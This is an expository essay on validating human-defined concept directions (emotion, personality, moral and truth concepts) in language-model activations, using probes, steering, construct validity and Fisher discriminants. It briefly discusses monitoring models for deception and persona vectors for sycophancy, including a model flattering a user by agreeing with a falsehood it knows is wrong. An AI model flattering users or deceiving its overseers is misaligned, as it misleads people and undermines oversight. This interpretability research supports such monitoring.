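# Validating a human-made ontology of concepts against the internals of AI models

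## What an ontology of concept directions is

In research on the insides of AI models, an ontology is a list of concepts, with their definitions and relations, that a researcher uses to describe what a model represents. For example, a researcher might list honesty, anger and certainty, define each in a sentence or two, and note how she expects them to relate (anger, perhaps, should have little to do with certainty). She then searches the internal numbers of a language model, a network that predicts text, for a pattern that goes with each concept. If she finds one for anger, she can measure how strong it is at any point in a conversation, and she can strengthen it and see what the model writes.

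The entries on her sheet are a priori concepts, meaning that they came from human reflection or an existing human theory before anyone examined the model. Defining them is a large part of the work, because one name can have several meanings. "Certainty" could mean how sure a speaker in the text is, or how sure the model is of its own answer. "Anger" could mean the word, an angry character, or a situation that would make most people angry. Each meaning needs different example texts, which can lead to a different pattern.

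### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one position in its input.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state after a layer as the state before it plus two contributions. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a small network that works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers often look for concepts in it.

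A concept direction is a vector, in the same space as a model's activations, that someone claims represents a concept. To score an activation against it, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the products. If the direction has length 1, the score is the projection of the activation onto it. For example, in a toy model whose activations have three numbers, the anger direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). An insulting email that produces the activation (2, 5, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a recipe that produces (−1, 5, 0.5) scores −0.2. The 5 is the largest number in both activations but doesn't affect either score, because the direction has a zero in that position.

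A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. In the toy model, it could be a rule that reports anger whenever the score exceeds 1. If the rule works on texts not used to build it, the concept is decodable. In steering, the experimenter instead adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation while the model runs, and sees how the output changes. Adding three times the anger direction to the recipe's activation gives (0.8, 5, 2.9), which scores 2.8. The experimenter then checks whether the model writes the recipe in an angrier tone.

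All this arithmetic presupposes that models store concepts as directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Barez and colleagues give, a concept has a direction φ with two properties. Adding φ to an activation, or subtracting it, shifts the model's behaviour accordingly, and projecting an activation on φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a claim about combinations: several concepts together correspond to the sum of their vectors. Under the strong version of the hypothesis this holds for every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum

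h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each weight α gives the strength of one concept on the present input. Under the weak version only some concepts work this way.

The weak version has good support because linear probes succeed for many concepts in many models, and steering along a single direction often changes behaviour in the intended way. The strong version looks wrong as a general law. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing it is false for some models, and Barez and colleagues list representations that depend on nonlinear interactions or are spread over several subspaces.

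A human-made list is still usable if only the weak version holds, but a failed search is then hard to interpret. If no direction is found for "certainty", the model may lack the concept, or it may represent it in a form that a search for directions misses. Even when a search succeeds, the direction it finds may not be the model's only representation of the concept, or a complete one. Barez and colleagues make this point about a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests.

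### What the list fixes and what each model supplies

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research by where it starts. In the concept-based approach, researchers propose concepts that a network might use and then search for the components that correspond to them. In reverse engineering, they first take the network apart and then ask what each part does. A human-made ontology belongs to the concept-based approach. The most popular reverse-engineering tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary during training, without being given a list of concepts.

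Chess illustrates the difference. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recall that researchers first looked in chess programs for human concepts such as king safety, and found internal correlates of them. A later team extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, that human players did not yet have and so could not have listed in advance. The team then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters.

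Learned features can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do, but the dictionary may lack the concept one wants. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a model's general pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text did. This route also involves human judgement, but later, when somebody has to name the features. Barez and colleagues discuss this as "the ontology question", since calling a feature a "borzoi detector" is a human and possibly subjective choice. The two routes can also find similar concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse decompositions yielded features with emotional, social and moral content, although no one had asked for them.

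In an a priori ontology, people define the concepts first and derive the vectors from the model afterwards. For example, in the Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion (12 stories on each of 100 topics). They then recorded the model's activations on the stories and estimated one vector for each word from averages of those activations.

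The vectors also differ slightly from the plain meaning of the emotion words. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, they track whichever emotion matters for the present passage and the text about to follow. They do not by themselves form a lasting record of how any character feels, including the AI assistant. A high score on "angry" therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is angry, and anyone who had defined the entry as "the assistant's current mood" would have had to rewrite the definition.

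A second model needs its own estimates even when the words stay the same, because the numbers in an activation don't have a shared meaning across models. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's computation.

In the toy example, a second model could compute exactly what the first one does but store the three numbers with the last one moved to the front. The insulting email would then produce (1, 2, 5) and the recipe (0.5, −1, 5). With the first model's anger direction, they would score 4.6 and 4.3, which barely separates them. With the second model's own anger direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), they would score 2.0 and −0.2, the same as in the first model.

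Real models differ in much more than the order of the numbers in their activations, and often the number of numbers differs too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares three models from a single laboratory. Activations have 2,048 numbers in two of the models and 4,096 in the third, so a direction from one of the smaller models cannot be multiplied with an activation of the larger one. Researchers can get around this in two ways. In re-extraction, they keep the definitions and examples and estimate new directions in each model. In mapping, they learn a translation between the two activation spaces and use it to convert the direction.

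### Lists that researchers have taken to models

Most of the lists in use come from psychology. Besides the 171 emotion words, there is the shorter classical list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies those six to models that process images as well as text. It takes examples from seven sources, including machine-written stories and photographs of faces, and derives a separate vector for each emotion from each source, making 42 vectors per model. The list does not determine whether a model's seven "anger" vectors are closely related.

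For personality, the usual starting point is the Big Five model, also called OCEAN after its traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *PERSONA* (2026) defines both poles of each trait and extracts ten vectors, one per pole. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) builds vectors separately in 14 models, using the Big Five and several other inventories. One of these is HEXACO, a six-trait model that includes "honesty-humility". This trait offers an existing definition of honesty, which is rather different from "does not state what it believes to be false".

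For morality, Reblitz-Richardson uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, the first three should belong together because they protect individuals, and the last three because they bind people into groups. Relations are even more explicit in hierarchies of objects. In WordNet, a database of English words, a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. If an ontology borrows this hierarchy, each link in it implies a claim about how the ontology's directions should be arranged.

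### Why one might want such a list, and why one might doubt it

One motive for such an ontology is monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the main goals of the field. Anyone who wants to watch for deception has to name it first. Persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, make the step from a name to a direction almost mechanical. A user enters the name of a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreeableness and flattery), with a short description. A language model then writes instructions that bring the trait out and instructions that suppress it, and the difference between the resulting activations gives the vector. Projecting the activation at the last token of a prompt onto this vector predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply before the model starts writing it.

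Another reason to use a fixed list is to compare models. Researchers can test every model for the same concepts, whereas two learned dictionaries may have no entries in common. Hewitt and colleagues have a broader aim, which is a shared language that lets people tell machines what they want and refer to what machines have learned.

However, they do not believe that existing words are adequate. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even concepts they seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. For example, they would rather give a new word to the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of film reviews and other test sentences. They argue that when the unit is named after sentiment, researchers who hope to find human-like concepts will tend to stop looking for ways it differs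 from human sentiment.

This is a position paper and the premise is an assumption, but some findings make it plausible. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. A model may also divide concepts more finely than the list does. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of a model with separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, and suggests that ethical concepts may be more prone to this kind of splitting than the concept of a cat.

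### The two questions

A working probe is weaker evidence than it seems that the list matches structure inside one model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the emotion protocol with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, and averages them over a text. These averages were enough to decode the emotion, even on new topics and in texts that never named it. In a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest, the other words indicate desperation even if "desperate" never appears. The probe's success may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the stories.

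Steering is harder to explain in that way, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding their vectors changed which activities Claude preferred. Without such evidence, the entry may be a stable but unused label, which a researcher can read consistently across prompts, formats or models but which names something the model does not use in the behaviour under test. The stated relations between concepts can also be wrong even when steering works. Blas and colleagues could steer models along the Big Five traits, but the traits then varied together in patterns that differ from a standard model of human personality.

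If the list holds in other models, the same definitions and examples should yield directions that pass the same tests and have the same relations to one another. The vectors themselves should not be expected to be identical, for the reason given in the toy example. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) attempts such a replication with 171 emotion vectors in a model that anyone can download and that has not been trained as an assistant. On ordinary text, the vectors often responded most strongly to contractions such as "don't" and to citation marks. Tokens like these, which have no conceptual content, made up 51.5% of the vectors' peaks, compared with 66.0% for random directions. The vectors do better than chance, but a label like "frightened" only partly describes them.

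Agreement between models can also mislead. If every model is given the same stories, and the stories about desperate people use different words from the others, researchers will probably be able to read a "desperate" direction from every model, even if none of the models uses it.

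## Stating what each concept must do to count as real

When a researcher says that an anger direction is "real", she could mean that a probe can detect anger in the activations, that the model relies on the direction when it generates text, or that other models have one too. These claims need different evidence, and a direction can pass one test and fail another, so it is better to state each claim separately, with a result that would refute it.

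| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | The probe identifies the concept in texts that played no part in building it | The probe does no better than chance on new texts |
| The reading is not a surface artefact | The probe still works when the wording, topic, length and format change | The probe fails once the telltale words are gone |
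| The concept is distinct from its neighbours | Where the concept and a rival come apart, the score follows the concept | The score follows the rival |
| It relates to other concepts as the list states | Scores rise and fall together where the list predicts it, and not elsewhere | A predicted relation is missing, or a strong one appears that the list excludes |
| The model uses it | Changing the direction changes the output in the way the label implies | The output stays the same, or breaks down in a way unrelated to the concept |
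| The role recurs in other models | Directions estimated from the same definitions pass the same tests there | They pass only in the first model, or other models contain them without using them |

The failures have different consequences. A stable but unused label may still be useful for sorting texts. If the score follows a rival concept, the only problem may be the direction's name.

Agreement between models fixes neither failure, nor does agreement between models and people. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from speed-dating transcripts. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Both had treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

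The six claims draw on philosophical work about representation and belief, and on a seventy-year-old debate in psychology about what tests measure.

### Representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Carrying information is not enough on its own, because smoke carries information about fire without representing it.

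She measures information in terms of entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a label. If half the statements in a test are true and half are false, the uncertainty about a statement's truth is 1 bit before anyone looks at the activations. The information that an activation h carries about the label Z is the part of this uncertainty that it removes:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can observe the last term directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than it. If a probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 0.7 bits of information about truth. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might have succeeded.

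To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter reduces that information, so that any plausible probe would recover less of it, and leaves information about other properties roughly unchanged. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". For example, suppose that after "the man with the children" a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". Without the information that the subject is singular, it should assign about 50% to each. If it instead assigned 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output might be worse, but it would still favor the singular verb, so the change would not be evidence that the model uses that information.

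The possibility of error matters because people often want to explain a model's failures. In one of Harding's toy examples, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. She can edit the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else, and check whether the model becomes more likely to judge the sentence grammatical. If it does, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

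*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from these criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding's verdicts hold only for a particular task, which makes them less general and so less useful as explanations. An ontology aims at general descriptions, but every experiment uses particular tasks. A reasonable compromise is to test each concept on more than one task, name those tasks, and claim nothing about other tasks.

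The meaning of "information" is also disputed. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske used the word in a sense that lets a state carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding's statistical measure avoids the problem because it describes a whole pattern of activations, any one of which can be wrong.

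### Belief

Some entries in an ontology, such as honesty and certainty, concern what the model itself takes to be the case. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the beliefs that a probe decodes are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
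- **Coherence:** they are consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite readings.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model draws on the state, in the role of a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy is not enough because researchers can check it only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as "believed by most Westerners" or "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent truth score should be high for either "even" or "odd" and low for the other. However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy coherence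 tests too. In their own earlier experiments, some truth probes failed when they added negated sentences.

It is also harder to show that a model uses a representation of a belief than one of grammar. If an experimenter edits the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on the output. A model trained to inform and a model trained to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different text.

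Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy condition to Harding's information condition, and their use condition to hers. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant, since anything that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no general counterpart in her account of linguistic properties.

Uniformity is the condition most open to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes a representation useful to the people studying the model. A model could track truth using one mechanism for statements about cities and another for arithmetic. So if a truth direction works only for cities, the researcher should narrow the entry to cities, not conclude that the model doesn't track truth elsewhere.

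### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem without being able to inspect the mind's internals. No single observation settles how anxious a person is, so an anxiety test can't be checked against a definitive measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed defining such an attribute, called a construct, by its place in a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observable things and to other constructs. A test is valid to the extent that its scores match the network's predictions.

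"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an invented example in which scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aims or values. Ambition should be related to those last three, so the test is unlikely to be measuring ambition.

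Psychologists now call the first kind of evidence convergent validity (the measure agrees with related measures) and the second discriminant validity (the measure does not vary with things it should be separate from). Pita makes a similar distinction between detecting a concept and distinguishing it from its neighbours. For instance, the moral concept of care involves suffering, but a text about suffering may be about fairness or loyalty instead. A probe built from texts about suffering and texts about gardening would not need to distinguish care from fairness or loyalty.

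Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, apply these ideas to embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. They criticise researchers for relabelling the distance between vectors as "novelty" or "bias". Suppose that one part of each vector encodes the concept and a separate part encodes the topic. The squared distance between two texts is then the sum of the squared distances in each part. If the texts differ by 1 in concept and by 3 in topic, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, and 90% of it comes from topic. The same caution applies to an ontology's relations, since two concept directions may be close only because their example texts share a setting.

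A very high correlation can also count against a measure. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, although some correlation is expected. They also want researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and at 0.60 with a relevant problem-solving task. Squaring these figures suggests that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity and, more tentatively, that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

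Few psychologists have followed this advice. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A researcher who borrows her ontology from a well-known questionnaire should therefore not assume that the relations in it are well established, even for people.

A network of relations may not be enough. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) contrasts the network approach with the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben prefers the network for benchmarks because the evidence for internal attributes such as "reasoning" in language models is fragmentary. I think Borsboom's requirement is more reasonable for concept directions than for benchmarks, since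 an experimenter can edit an activation and see what changes. The table therefore requires both that the stated relations hold and that the model use the concept.

A missing relation is hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures fail to correlate as expected, either measure or the theory may be at fault. With language models, the theory may also be right only about people. Freiesleben recommends starting from a mature human theory, partly because readers will understand the terms in their human sense, but expects that the network of relations may differ for models.

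It helps to decide before testing which relations are part of a concept's definition. If activation along an "honesty" direction rises when a model knowingly states falsehoods, the label is wrong. If honesty and agreeableness go together in people but not in a model, the label may still be right, and the difference is a finding about the model.

### The claims for truthfulness

"Truthfulness" here means that the model treats the statement it is processing as true. It differs from honesty, which concerns the model's own assertions.

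Researchers need to write down the thresholds before the experiment, because there are many ways to find a success afterwards. If a model has 40 layers and a useless direction has a 5% chance of passing at each, the chance that it passes at one or more is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the layers are independent, which they aren't, so the real figure would be lower. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of examples and applying the thresholds to another.

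Philosophy does not provide numerical thresholds, and for Harding, how much evidence is enough depends on what one wants to explain. The figures below are illustrative. They assume equal numbers of true and false statements, all of which the model classifies correctly when asked directly.

| Claim | Threshold | Alternative explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read it | 90% correct on topics absent from the examples used to build the probe | Chance, or facts specific to those examples |
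| It is not a surface artefact | 85% correct on negated and reworded statements, and 20 points better than a classifier that sees only the words | "Contains no negation" or "sounds like an encyclopaedia" |
| It is distinct from popular belief | 80% correct on truths that most people reject and falsehoods that most people accept | "Widely believed" |
| It is distinct from approval | When a user hopes for the opposite answer, the score moves by less than a tenth of the average gap between true and false statements | "Will be approved of" |
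| It obeys logic | A statement and its negation get opposite readings in 90% of pairs, and "A and B" reads as true only when both parts do in 85% of cases | A loose association with familiar facts |
| It relates to certainty as stated | Certainty correlates below 0.2 with the truth score, but above 0.3 with the score's distance from its midpoint | "Sounds confident" |
| The model uses it | Removing the direction moves the model's true-or-false answers at least halfway to 50/50, while removing a random direction moves them less than a tenth of the way | A readable but unused label, or general damage |
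| The role recurs | At least four of five models from different families meet all the thresholds above | A peculiarity of one model |

The threshold for popular belief applies only to statements on which truth and popular belief disagree. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 statements, a direction that tracked popular belief perfectly would be 95% accurate and look like an excellent truth direction. But it would be wrong on all of the other 50, which might include "Lightning can strike the same place twice", a true statement that contradicts a proverb. A candidate truth direction that scored 60% on those 50 would do better than chance but still miss the threshold, and the researcher would have to record the failure.

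"Widely believed by experts" is a harder rival to exclude, because experts reject almost no settled facts. One option is to use facts on which no expert has an opinion, such as whether "river" is the third word in a list the user has just typed.

The entry for certainty shows why a relation between concepts has to be precise. Certainty should be high when the truth score is very high or very low, rather than rising steadily with the score, because a model can be just as sure that "Penguins can fly" is false as that "Paris is in France" is true.

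True-or-false questions are a narrow test of whether a model uses the truth score, since it might have a mechanism only for answering them. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test. A user says that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the truth score to give advice. Another test, based on Harding's misrepresentation criterion, is to correct the score on statements that the model gets wrong, which should make the right answer more likely.

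### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that tests like these can identify a belief. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Accepted claims guide action, appear in many domains and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so an internal state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be only acceptance.

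According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe the system in many situations while changing the evidence and the stakes, which ordinary probing experiments don't do.

They support the argument with a case from neuroscience. Some fish generate weak electric fields to find their way in the dark. Researchers had studied their nervous systems by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such broad signals were mainly used for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

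Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because the models provide little behavioural evidence. One can find out what a person believes by offering her a bet, but a model cannot collect the winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can inspect all of its activations. This argument has weakened since 2024, because models now do more than answer questions. Friedman and Duede mention systems that run searches, write code and send emails, and researchers can observe this behaviour under different conditions.

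A better reply is that behavioural and internal evidence help answer different questions. When a model agrees with a user's false statement, it may have the fact wrong, or it may have the fact right and be flattering the user. The output can be identical in both cases, but a truth score that has passed the tests above could separate them. Those tests also already include behaviour, since the test for use looks for a change in what the model writes. Cronbach and Meehl likewise held that an admissible construct must be relevant to behaviour. The objection therefore defeats the idea that a probe alone can establish a belief, but not the method that combines internal and behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede allow that work on internals may produce important results, though they doubt that it is even the largest part of the explanation.

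Their example can go into the list of claims. The researcher presents the same statement with the same evidence in a casual chat and in a setting where a mistake would have serious consequences. She requires the truth score to differ by less than a tenth of the usual gap between the scores of true and false statements. She then adds strong evidence against the statement and requires the score to change by at least half that gap. If the score changes with the stakes but not with the evidence, "accepted for present purposes" is a better label than "true".

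If both change the score, the result is ambiguous. Friedman and Duede point out that on some theories a person's beliefs are themselves fragmented, and different contexts bring out different ones. A score that changed with the context could therefore reflect either acceptance or a fragmented belief, and the researcher would need to test more contexts before deciding which to call it.

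## Extracting a direction and checking that it can be read

To apply any of these tests, a researcher first needs a direction. She usually gets one by collecting texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, recording the model's activations on both, and calculating how the two groups differ. The calculation is short, but its result depends heavily on the choice of texts.

### Contrast examples and confounds

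In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) automated that choice for 500 concepts. For each concept, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses to ordinary instructions and work the concept into each one. For contrast, they collected 72 responses to other instructions, without mentioning the concept, from the model they were studying, a version of Google's Gemma 2.

The positive and contrast examples differ in more than the concept. Different models wrote the two groups, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect writing style. If the concept comes from programming, all the positive examples answer programming instructions, compared with about 15% of the contrast examples, so the direction may also partly reflect whether the text is code.

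A confound is a difference of this kind, which goes along with the concept in the examples but is not part of it. Suppose that anger adds a vector c to a text's activation, and that exclamation marks add another vector, f. If 80% of the angry texts and 20% of the calm ones contain exclamation marks, the averages of the two groups differ by

c + (0.8 − 0.2) f = c + 0.6 f

Collecting more texts in the same way only brings the result closer to c + 0.6 f. To cancel f, the researcher has to make exclamation marks equally common in both groups.

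Labels can introduce confounds too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, wanted a direction for "unknown", so they labelled trivia questions by whether a model answered correctly in any of six attempts. But the models said they didn't know in response to 68% to 92% of the questions they never answered correctly, depending on the model. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge, so "about to decline" would be a more accurate name for it than "does not know".

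Researchers can guard against a confound by using contrast examples that share it. Wu and colleagues tested their probes on "hard negatives", texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For anger, this could be a text about people who cross a road, since "cross" can also mean angry.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) applied the idea more systematically, to a list of 188 elements of the programming language Python. For the "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops, and the other contains the word "for" inside comments, text strings or names. A generator chooses everything else, such as variable names and nearby statements, at the rates found in a large collection of real code, and records every choice.

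Only the records showed that the matching had partly failed. For eight kinds of statement, some neighbouring statement was 19 to 68 percentage points more common in one set than in the other, although the design allowed a difference of at most 15. When Wilam corrected for this imbalance, the result for the "with" statement changed 5.5 times as much as it did when the generator produced a fresh set of prompts.

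### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

Write μ₁ for the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ for the average on texts without it. The mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

It joins the centres of the two groups and ignores how widely each group spreads. The Fisher discriminant takes the spread into account. It uses the within-class covariance S, a square table with one row and one column for each number in an activation. The diagonal entries give each number's variance among texts of the same group, and the other entries describe how pairs of numbers rise and fall together. The discriminant is

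w ∝ S⁻¹Δμ

where ∝ means that only the direction matters and not the length. Of all directions, this one puts the average scores of the two groups furthest apart, relative to the spread of scores within each group.

Researchers often measure how well a direction works as a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then

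AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀSw)

Here d′ is the gap between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The function Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose that

Δμ = (1, 0) and S = [[4, 1.9], [1.9, 1]]

Angry texts then average 1 higher than calm texts on the first number, while both groups have the same average on the second. Within each group, the standard deviation is 2 for the first number and 1 for the second, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The second number might measure informality, while the first depends on both anger and informality.

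The mean difference uses only the first number. The averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 2, so d′ is 0.5 and the AUROC is about 0.64. The discriminant points along (1, −1.9), so its score is the first number minus 1.9 times the second. The averages are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group falls to 4 − 2 × 1.9 × 1.9 + 1.9² = 0.39, so the standard deviation is about 0.62. This raises d′ to 1.6 and the AUROC to about 0.87.

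For example, a calm but very informal text might produce the activation (3.8, 2), and an angry but formal one (1, 0). The calm text looks angrier on the first number alone. The discriminant gives the calm text 3.8 − 1.9 × 2 = 0 and the angry text 1, so it correctly ranks the angry text as angrier.

Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.47, −0.88). Most of it lies along an axis on which angry and calm texts have the same average. It detects anger well because it cancels out informality, but steering with it would mostly push the model towards formal text. The best direction for reading a concept is therefore not always the direction along which texts with and without the concept differ on average.

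Neuroscientists who decode brain activity face the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to places in the brain that carry no relevant signal, in order to cancel noise they share with other places. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* credits Haufe and colleagues with the remedy, which is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data. In the toy model, multiplying S by (1, −1.9) gives (0.39, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

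In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers, and researchers usually have fewer examples than that. S then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker solve this by adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry:

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ makes the direction depend heavily on the estimated covariance, and a very large λ brings it back to the mean difference. In the toy model, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1.9):

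| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1.9) | 0.87 |
| 1 | (1, −0.95) | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | (1, −0.54) | 0.68 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.64 |

The value 2.5 is the average of the two variances in S. Sadeghi and Becker call this average τ and express λ in multiples of it, because activations are far larger in some models than in others. In the toy model, λ = 0 gives the best readings because S is known exactly. When S is estimated from limited data, a larger λ can work better.

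### Reading well and steering well

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the best reading and steering directions are in three models from different families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with true and false answers. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They used half of the data to estimate the directions for 13 values of λ and for the mean difference, and tested them on the other half.

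Pushing harder along any direction changes the output more, so they compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The divergence is zero if the predictions do not change.

Reading worked best near λ = τ. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe for reading steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, measured by the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one.

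For sentiment, when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for reading and steering, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. The best probe had at first seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, but it used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence.

The explanation is similar to the one for the toy model. The cosine between the direction at λ = τ and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46 (1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular), and the limit on side effects allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard.

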